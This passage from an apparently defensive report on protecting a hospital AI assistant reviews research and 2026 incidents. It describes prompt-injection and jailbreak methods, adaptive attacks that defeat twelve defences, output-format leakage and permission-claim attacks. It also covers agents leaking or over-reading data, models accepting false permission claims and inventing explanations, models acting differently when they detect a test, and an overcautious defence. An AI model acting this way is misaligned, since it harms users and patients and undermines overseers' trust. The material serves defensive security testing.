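| Consent rules in the prompt only | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Complete FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without detailed instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without interception by code | 28.4% | 81.2% |
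| Checking model replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checking model replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0% |

The interception matters most for security because its code ensures that a check takes place. The model that compares the texts is also essential, since it decides what counts as a disclosure.

FlowSeal is also overcautious. When the data's owner was willing to consent, its agent shared only 32.7% of the items it should have shared, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences. The agent often failed to ask for consent. At the hospital, this could mean that a care company never receives information the patient was willing to share.

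Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, but in the FIDES paper, code checks the policy before each tool call. A more important difference between the two systems is that FIDES trusts the user's message, while FlowSeal is designed for requesters who may be dishonest. FlowSeal's tests don't cover prompt injection, so a hospital that faces both dishonest requesters and prompt injection would need protection against each.

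### Data the agent may use and data it can reach

An honest physician asks the agent to complete an insurer's online form and gives it a short summary of the case. The form requires a policy number that isn't in the summary, so the agent searches the patient's full record and also reads the family history and a relative's telephone number. The form has an optional box for helpful background, and the agent fills it with what it has read.

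*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing policy number an "information gap". The user authorised the agent to use only the summary, but the agent could access much more. The researchers tested four kinds of task, including a medical intake form, with three agent frameworks and models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The websites contained extra fields and text suggesting that more information would help, but no hidden instructions.

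The researchers scored each completed form from 0% to 100% according to how many kinds of unauthorised data it contained and how sensitive that data was. The scores averaged 36.2%. A separate score for data about other people, such as relatives, averaged 38.6%.

Adding the missing item to the summary often reduced disclosure. Claude Haiku 4.5's disclosure score on the medical form, for example, fell from 81.3% to 44.5%. But on the travel form, several models disclosed more when nothing was missing, apparently because they focused more on the optional fields. When an email address was missing, some agents invented one, which protected the user's data but ruined the application.

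Telling the agent which sources and fields it could use eliminated disclosure on the medical form. It also reduced the completion rate from 41.7% to about 30%, and the agents still opened some of the forbidden sources. Across all four tasks and three frameworks, agents with this instruction completed 29.8% of tasks, and completed 23.3% of all tasks without disclosing anything. By these figures, about 22% of the completed tasks leaked data. Elsewhere, the paper gives 77%, which seems to be the share of all runs that did not end in a completed form free of leaks.

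Cheong and colleagues then added a check at submission. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compares each field of the finished form with the user's summary and clears any optional field whose content doesn't come from the summary. In tests with three models, this check reduced the average disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2% and the score for other people's data from 43.9% to 1.4%. The check never changes required fields, so the task success rate stayed at 65%, but sensitive details that GPT-5.4 had written into those fields remained.

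A check at submission, such as the physician's approval of the finished form, comes too late to keep the family history out of the agent's context. The hospital can keep it out by running this task under an account that can read only the fields the form needs, including the policy number. The submission check is still useful for a browser agent that works in a user's logged-in accounts, where nobody has set such limits.

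### Rewriting a call instead of blocking it

Sometimes a call is appropriate but contains too much detail. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks about the weather near her oncologist. The agent sends the weather service the name and street address of a cancer centre, although the service needs only the city. Blocking the call would leave the user without a forecast, and allowing it would reveal that she may have cancer.

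ToolMinimize rewrites the call before it is sent. It can delete optional fields, and it can generalize values, shorten them, or replace them with artificial ones. These changes are based on the tool's published list of fields and on rules for common tools such as calendars and maps. If the hospital assistant tried to put "Chemotherapy with Dr Patel" into an outside calendar, ToolMinimize could change the title to "Appointment".

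Li and Xu calculate a "privacy cost" for each call by adding up *S* × *E* × *N* for the sensitive items detected in it. *S* is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. *E* is the exposure, from 0.2 for a program on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company without a data agreement. *N* is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. In the weather example, the centre's name scores 4 and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. Sending only the city reduces the total to 0.

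In tests on 20 everyday requests, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B included unnecessary sensitive data in 81% to 88% of their calls. Adding a privacy instruction lowered this to between 36% and 76%. In a larger test on 307 calls from GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and the same Llama model, ToolMinimize cut the average privacy cost by 81% to 92%, depending on the model, and typically took less than two milliseconds per call. Today's models are much more capable and may share less unnecessary data to begin with.

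The reductions include only data that ToolMinimize detects. Its standard version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as names and telephone numbers, and adding a language-processing tool raised this to 73.9%. The score also ignores surplus details inside a field that the tool needs. For example, if the tool needs the body of an email, a mention there of the sender's recent job loss adds nothing to the score. An optional check by a language model removes such details and raises the reduction to between 85% and 96%, but adds about 0.8 seconds per call.

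Li and Xu report that 100% of the rewritten calls were valid, meaning they had the right format and kept the fields marked as necessary, but a valid call doesn't guarantee a useful result. When they ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 produced an equivalent result. In the other four, which involved maps, ToolMinimize had removed an address that the route required. In a separate test, ToolMinimize made unnecessary changes in two of 20 harmless scenarios.

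The hospital could have the same problem when it arranges a home visit, because a care company that receives only the city can't find the patient. The address should therefore be marked as necessary for that tool, and the physician or nurse should see any change before the message goes out.

Labels are still needed with rewriting, but the two can conflict. If a model that has read the diagnosis writes "Please visit on Friday", the sentence gets the diagnosis's label even though it reveals nothing about the diagnosis. A rule based on labels would then block the message to the care company. The hospital can avoid this by having ordinary code build the message from the address and the date, each with its own label, so that nothing in it comes from the diagnosis.

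## Testing the controls against attackers who adapt

Most of the tests described so far used fixed attacks, which researchers wrote or collected in advance. A real attacker can read a refusal, change the request and send it again. Security researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker revises it to beat a particular defence.

A detector that blocks 99% of a public list of old jailbreaks may not stop an administrator who wants a colleague's diagnosis, because she is unlikely to work through that list. She will try something, see what happens and reword it, and she can keep doing so for weeks.

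### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

They used four methods and picked the ones they expected to work best against each defence. Gradient attacks use the target model's internal calculations to decide which words to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for text that gets closer to the goal. Search keeps a pool of candidate attacks and uses a language model to rewrite the most promising ones. The fourth method was a competition with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

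The table shows the best automated result against each defence. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used each defence's own benchmark where they could. The AgentDojo figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MELON, which protected Llama 3.3 70B, and MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. A dash marks the defences tested on other benchmarks.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
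|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text with delimiters | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised safety wording to the prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 5% | 96% |
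| Protect AI | Small classifier | 15% | 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Small classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Small classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial detector | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret code | – | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares tool calls | 23% | 95% |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are defences that change only the prompt. In the set-ups most favourable to them, fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time or less. Search-based attacks beat both defences at least 95% of the time on three of the four models tested. On the fourth, GPT-5 Mini, they succeeded 47% of the time against one defence and 69% against the other.

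The results for GPT-5 Mini also show how misleading a fixed test can be. The fixed attack never worked on the model, even without a defence, but search succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. A tester who ran only the fixed attack would have concluded that the model needed no defence.

Three of the four detectors let through 90% or more of the adaptive attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag ordinary mail. The detectors already reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Gemini completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence, 59% with Model Armor and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. It completed 72% with Prompt Guard, but that detector barely reduced the success of even the fixed attacks.

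People beat every challenge in the competition. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 attempts at each, and at least one person beat each scenario. This compares a single run of the program with the combined results of many people. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

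None of the 12 defences uses code to restrict which data an agent can read. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. The study therefore provides no evidence for or against column permissions or fixed tools.

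### What the attackers were given

The search program received each detector's confidence score along with its verdict. The hospital would keep that score in a restricted log, so a defender could object that the test made the attack too easy. Nasr and colleagues reply that security research normally assumes an attacker who knows the design, so that a test measures the strength of the defence itself.

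Some of the results also cover less informed attackers. Search beat MELON in 76% of cases without details of how MELON works, and in 95% with full details. The competition's organisers didn't tell participants whether a defence was present. But participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which the author of a referral letter can't do, so the exact rates may be too high for that kind of attacker.

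The budgets were also large, at 800 attempts per scenario, but most successful searches needed far fewer. The median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model, and an administrator could send 13 messages in an afternoon. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't really secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. This standard is fair for a public chatbot but harsh for an assistant whose users all log in by name, because each failed attempt could be flagged and lead a supervisor to question the user.

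The researchers mostly attacked one defence at a time, whereas a hospital would use several. They report that combining detectors did not stop their attacks, but they give no figures. They also tested MetaSecAlign, a trained model, with a detector in front of it. Search attacks succeeded in 96% of cases against the model alone, 95% when Prompt Guard protected it and 64% with PIGuard. Even the pairing with PIGuard would therefore fail most of the time.

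Detectors remain useful against unskilled attackers, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. PIGuard cut the fixed attack's success rate on Gemini from 30% to 0%. A defence can also make skilled attackers work harder. In one competition challenge, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it. The additional failed attempts are useful to a hospital that investigates repeated flags.

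### Fixed and adaptive tests in late 2026

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use websites, as a hospital's agent might to complete an insurer's form. The attacker controls a pop-up and tries to make the agent sign in to a fake page, grant a permission or download a file. In the adaptive version, the attacker knows how the defence works, but not its weights, and gets up to ten attempts at each page.

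Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over 11 defences for agents that read a page's code and 10 for agents that see only screenshots. Most of these defences had also failed against fixed attack pages, which succeeded on average 81% of the time against the first group and 78% against the second. One reason is that many of the defences examine screenshots, where the harmful destination did not appear. Adaptation made the most difference against the few defences that had seemed to work.

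| Defence | Agent reads page code: fixed | Agent reads page code: adaptive | Agent sees screenshots only: fixed | Agent sees screenshots only: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (detector for screenshots) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the task) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples of caution in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

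A buyer who relied on the fixed test would have chosen SnapGuard and expected it to stop about four attacks in five.

These agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model. The successful pages, unchanged, also worked in 84% to 95% of runs on two other open-weight models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters. An attacker could therefore practise on one agent and then attack another, whose owner would not see the failed practice attempts.

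The researchers also retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. The new version stopped every attack in the fixed set of pages, but it flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups with one kind of agent and 77% with the other, up from about 1%. They didn't report testing the retrained version against an attacker who adapted to it.

The layered defence by Bayoumi and colleagues, which adds safety instructions to every message and has the model review each answer, also did worse against an attacker that could retry. The attacker was another language model, which had ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests.

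| Defence | Qwen: fixed | Qwen: ten attempts | Llama: fixed | Llama: ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the safety reminder and spotlighting were indistinguishable on the fixed test. When the attacker had ten attempts, spotlighting failed about twice as often as the reminder. According to Bayoumi and colleagues, this is likely because an attacker can persuade the model to stop treating a message as mere data, but has less to argue against in a plain safety reminder.

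Most of the attacker's gain came from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, the attacker beat the layered defence 48 times when it could read the replies and 41 times when it learned only that each attempt had failed. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Vague refusals may still protect facts about a patient, but on this evidence they would do little to stop a persistent attacker.

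### How small chances add up

If each attempt is independent and has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A detector's owner might be satisfied with a 2% rate even though an administrator with a free week might have time to make enough attempts for one to succeed.

Real attempts aren't independent. They can succeed less often than the formula predicts because some targets are much harder than others. If an attack always works on 2 tasks out of 100 and never works on the other 98, its average success rate is 2%, but repeating it 100 times on one randomly chosen task still gives only a 2% chance of success. Attempts can also succeed more often than predicted, because an attacker learns what fails and tries something else.

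The formula can be far off, as figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat took them from the model's February 2026 system card (the developer's report on its tests). When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt. In the test, it had reached only 78.6% by the 200th, which suggests that some scenarios were very hard to break. With the extra safeguards, the rate was 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

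Bayoumi and colleagues also measured a lower attack success rate than the formula predicts. If ten attempts were independent and each had a 9.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 64% of the time, but they measured 45% against the layered defence on Qwen.

The average number of successes is easier to predict, because the attempts don't have to be independent. If the hospital receives 100 malicious letters and each has a 2% chance of working, it should expect two successes on average, though both may exploit the same weakness. To find the chance that a determined attacker gets in at least once, the hospital has to measure the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

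### How today's strongest models do

Frontier models have become much harder to manipulate since Nasr and colleagues ran their experiments, but published figures for the same model can differ enormously.

Developers tend to report the lowest attack success rates. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved most on its predecessor in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios in the model's system card, although a true success rate of up to about 2% would be consistent with that result. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

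OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained against models that were learning to resist it. The attacker found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that were new to it, compared with 13% for human testers. People had done better than the search program in the 2025 competition, but given GPT-Red's results, a hospital that tests only with people may now miss attacks that a program would find.

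GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The company also checked for over-refusal and found no loss of ordinary abilities. But because the model trained against GPT-Red, the 0.05% rate may be weak evidence of how it handles other attackers. The rate is also an average, and the model could be weaker against some types of attack. For one class of direct injection, OpenAI reports only that the attack success rate fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10%.

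*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services, gives less favourable results. It places attacks based on real incidents in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and counts outcomes such as stolen data or ransomware. The table shows its results beside the developers' and Gray Swan's. The margins are PromptArmor's 95% confidence intervals.

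| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | FrontierBreach | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
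| GPT-5.6 Sol | FrontierBreach | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | FrontierBreach | 50.0% ± 7.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did hundreds of times worse in FrontierBreach than in OpenAI's own test. The two tests use different attacks and tasks, so both figures can be correct. Security vendors also have a commercial reason to publish benchmarks that models fail, while developers have a reason to publish ones that models pass. FrontierBreach's margins of error are too wide to rank GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 reliably, but the gap between those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi is clear.

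Resistance to injection and resistance to jailbreaks can also change in different directions. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its answers, so a hospital with its own system prompt may see different results.

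A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic found that in 43% of transcripts from general behaviour tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5 (discussed in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, so the finding probably applies to Fable 5.2 as well. However, cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

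### A test procedure for the hospital

These rates can't replace a test of the hospital's own assistant. The hospital can run that test on a copy of the system filled with invented patient records. The copy should resemble the real system as closely as possible, partly so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

Testers begin by writing down who the attackers are, what they know and what they may try. Otherwise, the controls may do well only because the attack was weak.

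| Attacker | Knows | May try | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | The access rules and every refusal she receives | 100 messages over several weeks | A colleague's diagnosis |
| Author of a referral letter | The product's public documentation | 20 letters, without seeing the agent's replies | Patient data sent to an outside address |
| Coordinator at a care company | The task and the messages sent to the company | 30 replies in a shared task | A diagnosis that the visit doesn't require |

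The testers should also run a stronger version of each attacker that knows how every control works and sees the detector's scores. If the control still stops this attacker, the hospital doesn't have to rely on secrecy. If only the stronger attacker succeeds, the hospital knows which details it must keep private.

The administrator's attempts should extend over several sessions, because checks that read only the current request can miss intent spread across sessions (Rao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FragFuse*).

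#### Each control alone

Testing only the complete system can leave some controls almost untested. Suppose testers run 200 attacks and the detector stops 190. If the database blocks the remaining 10, its permissions have passed only 10 tests, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

When testing controls written in code, testers can assume that the attacker has already persuaded the model. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova needed this approach in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) to test ELBA, a system in which an agent acts by writing short programs and code rejects any program that breaks the policy. Every model they tried, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all 105 attacks in part of AgentDojo without help, so those results showed nothing about ELBA.

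Zhou and colleagues changed the test so that any injection a helper agent received replaced its task with the attacker's instructions. Without the policy, between 16% and 42% of injections succeeded, depending on the model. With the policy, all four models resisted all 735 injections. AgentDojo had scored 29 runs as successful attacks, but they reviewed those runs by hand and found no violation. However, the policy reduced the number of tasks Claude Opus 4.8 completed under attack from 557 of 735 to 312.

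The hospital can test its field rules more simply, without involving the model. A script logs in under each role, requests every field through every tool and compares the results with the table of permitted fields. The hospital should fix any mismatch before anyone tests the agent. A similar script can test the check on outgoing mail by trying to send each kind of restricted data to an outside address.

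Testing the detector requires an attacker, either a person or a program, that adapts. For this test, the testers switch off the other controls and record how many attempts the attacker needs to get a forbidden request past the detector.

#### The whole system

With every control on, the testers rerun the full attacks and mix in harmless tasks from each role. Some of the harmless tasks should resemble attacks, such as a physician's question about a fatal dose of potassium or a referral letter full of instructions. A test that contained only attacks would have shown no flaws in the retrained version of WARD.

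The testers also run the harmless tasks with the controls off, so they can tell which failures the controls caused. During injection attacks, they should check whether the physician still gets her answer.

The hospital should use the log wherever possible to measure whether attacks succeed, with separate counts of forbidden calls attempted, restricted fields read and data that left the system. Zhang and colleagues similarly recorded whether each website agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it and completed the harmful action. The hospital should also count forbidden actions, such as a changed record or an unwanted email, even if no data leaks.

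Some results take judgement to score, such as a vague answer that may reveal a diagnosis. A single model acting as judge can be wrong, and an automated attacker may learn to produce outputs that the judge marks as successes without reaching its goal. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen and checked their successful attacks by hand. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests, counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. A hospital with a few dozen apparent successes can have a person read them all.

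#### Repeating the test

Testers should fix the number of attempts in advance and report how many series of attempts succeeded by the 1st, 10th and 100th attempt. They should also run the test more than once, because a request that the system blocks in one run may get through in the next. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their test, about a quarter of the individual requests had a different outcome, even though the totals didn't change.

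Such a test can be inexpensive. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per harmful request on a single consumer graphics card, and about 165 hours for all eight adaptive runs. Their models were small, so a hospital that pays for a frontier model would spend more, but it could start with the few dozen requests that matter most to it.

After repairing a weakness, testers should let the attacker develop new attacks against the repaired system, because replaying the old ones shows only that the repair works against those. They should also rerun the harmless tasks, since a stricter detector may have started to block them.

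## What failures in deployed agents show

A hospital can test only for attacks its testers think of, so it should also study how agents have failed in use. The best-documented cases from 2026 come from other industries, but a hospital assistant could lack the same controls those agents lacked.

### A recovery tool that never checked the email address

Instagram has an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of their accounts. Attackers began using it to take over accounts on 17 April 2026, and Instagram's owner, Meta, discovered this 44 days later. Meta reported 20,225 affected people in its filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General.

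The tool's confirmation step sent a code to an email address supplied by whoever was chatting, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*, so the code proved only that the person had access to that address. Security Boulevard's *Meta AI Support Data Breach Affects Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that the tool never checked whether the address belonged to the account. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were safe from this method.

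Meta's lawyer wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug, as quoted in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026). The Next Web blames the chatbot for treating the person it was talking to as the account's owner. Either way, a jailbreak detector would probably have missed these requests, because real owners make the same ones. A rule in the tool limiting codes to the address on file would have stopped them, but owners who had lost access to that address would then need another way to prove who they are.

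Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the reset links and made affected users change their passwords, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20000 accounts*. The first fix may not have been enough, since The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports takeovers a day after Meta declared the problem solved.

### Prompt rules that judged only the question

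Quarkslab, a security company, tested a client's support assistant before its public launch. Rules in the system prompt made the assistant refuse questions about itself. El Yadini (2026) reports in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* that the first 129 attempts all asked for information about the assistant in some way, and all failed.

The testers then specified a format for the answer instead of asking for information. The first leak came on attempt 131. Further attempts revealed the assistant's tool calls and their arguments, how its safety classifier had labeled messages, and internal procedures meant only for support staff. The system prompt never leaked. The rules applied to users' requests, and no control checked the assistant's replies.

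El Yadini calls output filtering the only fix that holds. For the internal procedures, it may be possible to prevent the leak before the output stage by running the document search with the customer's own permissions, so that it would not return documents meant for staff. This works only if the assistant can help customers without those documents.

Quarkslab, which sells security testing, is the only source for this case. It kept the customer's name confidential and demonstrated the leak on a simplified copy of the assistant running GPT-4.1-mini. The demonstration shows how the leak works, but not how often the attack would succeed against the real assistant.

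### Confidential mail that labels didn't protect

Rules enforced by ordinary code can fail too. In January 2026, customers found that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Copilot read these emails in the Sent and Draft folders despite rules meant to block its access.

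The customers had set up their labels and rules correctly, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*. The fault was in Microsoft's code. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February but did not disclose how many organisations the bug affected.

In its defence, Microsoft said that nobody received a summary of mail they could not already open, according to CPO Magazine. That limits the harm, but the rule was also supposed to keep the mail away from the AI tool. If a hospital barred its AI assistant from psychiatric notes and the rule failed this way, a physician who is allowed to open those notes probably wouldn't notice. A daily script could detect the failure by having the assistant request a restricted test document and raising an alarm if the request succeeds.

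### Data taken through the user's own session

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Adversa AI showed that a prepared web page could make Grok, an AI assistant, leak data when a user asked it to summarize the page. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* lists the leaked data as the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the current conversation. This was a demonstration, and Gridinsoft describes no confirmed mass breach.

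According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), safety checks typically scan a page as fixed text, which the researchers believe is why they miss instructions that become readable only later. In the attack, the input check failed and Grok opened an outside web address that contained the user's data. A check on that outgoing request could still have stopped the leak.

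Adversa reported the problem on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. Adversa and Gridinsoft both sell security products, but Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reports that Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared.

In the same week, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Copilot. A crafted link could run an attacker's request in the victim's logged-in session and take data from services connected to the account, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026). Copilot needed to check that the user had made the request, because it came from the victim's own account and would have passed a permissions check.

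Ars Technica describes this as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot for businesses, but Sri Lanka CERT identifies the consumer edition. In its advisory, Microsoft names the product as "Copilot Web" and reports no known exploitation. The Next Web describes a similar flaw, disclosed in June, that did affect the business edition. Microsoft fixed both flaws on its own servers.

The August fix came about eight months after the security company Varonis reported the problem, according to the United Nations University. A hospital can't leave a leak open that long, so it needs its own way to switch off a tool while the supplier repairs it.

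Microsoft is also introducing a setting that lets administrators stop Copilot from using mail from outside senders in its answers, with the stated aim of reducing the influence of untrusted content (Microsoft, 2026). The hospital could use such a setting for tasks that involve only internal mail, but the setting would also exclude the referral letters that physicians want summarised.

### Leaks without an attacker

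Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding assistant, uploaded users' entire code repositories to storage the company controlled. Repositories often contain passwords and access keys. In one test, it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

SpaceXAI had agreed not to retain some customers' data, and says it kept none of it. But such an agreement doesn't limit what the program sends. After a researcher published the findings, the uploads stopped without users installing an update, and SpaceXAI promised to delete everything it had received. Customers had no obvious way to verify the deletion, so they may still need to replace any passwords in their repositories.

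Claude Code leaked secrets through a feature meant to help with safety checks. Developers can permanently approve a command so that the agent stops asking about it, and Claude Code saves the approval in a file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories. Apiiro found another 1,160 in shared settings, saved agent conversations and the repositories' edit histories. In addition to the approval step, the developers needed a scan for secrets before publishing their files.

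*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file, so it read all the computer's variables instead and exposed live passwords. The assistant also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. The case appears to come from NordLayer, which sells network security software, so it is weaker evidence than the other two. But it resembles the over-reading that Zhang and colleagues measured, and a tool that returns only the setting the agent needs would remedy both.

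### What real attackers typed

Attackers use AI agents too, and some have accidentally left their conversations with these agents on the open internet. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, analyses records from machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos is the threat-research group of Cisco, which sells security products.

The researchers found that most of the time, an attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. They found no sophisticated technique for disguising a request. Attackers commonly claimed that they owned the target system, were taking part in a hacking competition, or were looking for flaws under a company's bug bounty programme. Some attackers split a task across sessions. One saved a claim of permission in the agent's memory, so that it applied to every later session.

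In one case, a model objected to a mass-mailing project because the recipients had never signed up. The operator replied that they were former users of his own site, and the model accepted this without evidence. The mailing lists had names that suggested the addresses came from other companies, but the model invented an explanation for the names.

Some models asked for proof, such as a written agreement to test a company's systems. Refusals could come too late. One model resisted improving a tool for overloading websites, but only after building a working version.

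Talos calls its collection "significant" but doesn't give the total number of conversations or attackers, or the share of requests that models refused. The cases vary widely in size. One operator left 64 sessions, while another left two very long ones containing more than 4,200 tool actions.

The sample also includes only people careless enough to expose their records, so more skilled attackers may be missing. For one operator, Talos recovered instruction files and results but no conversation. Talos couldn't always tell criminals from authorised security testers, so some claims of permission may have been true. It also wasn't trying to test whether agents protect restricted fields, so the hospital can't use the analysis to estimate how often an administrator's claim of an emergency would work.

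### Why the conversation can't prove permission

Talos researcher Nick Biasini acknowledges in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that models have to help professional security testers. This is difficult because honest and dishonest users can type the same request.

How much a claim should change the model's estimate depends on who would make it:

odds of permission after the claim = odds before × (share of permitted users who would make it ÷ share of other users who would make it)

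If 90% of both groups would claim permission, the ratio is 1 and the claim provides no information. Once attackers learn that a claim works, more of them will make it, and the ratio will fall further.

Asking for proof helps only if something outside the conversation checks it. An administrator can make up an approval number as easily as an emergency. Meta's tool asked for a code but let the requester choose where it was sent. The check has to use information that the requester can't supply or change, such as the role attached to a login, the staff roster, or an approval that a supervisor enters from a separate account.

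Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* cites OWASP's advice to enforce permissions in the systems behind the model. Convective, a consultancy, sells this kind of work, but the Meta case supports the advice. The hospital's code should look up permissions again for every sensitive call and ignore any recorded in the agent's memory, since a user may have put them there.

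A request from a stolen account can still pass these checks. According to Axios, some of the attackers Talos studied appeared to be using compromised company AI accounts. If someone steals a physician's login, the role and roster checks will both pass, and the hospital will have to detect the misuse from the account's activity.

### Signs to watch for

The cases suggest four signs that the hospital can look for in its logs.

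| Sign | Example at the hospital | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A read wider than the task | A question about potassium returns the whole record | Pause further reads and sending in that session, then find out whether the agent or the tool chose the extra fields |
| Repeated refusals, then success | An administrator gets a diagnosis after six refusals | Suspend the account's access to restricted fields through the assistant, then have a person read the whole series |
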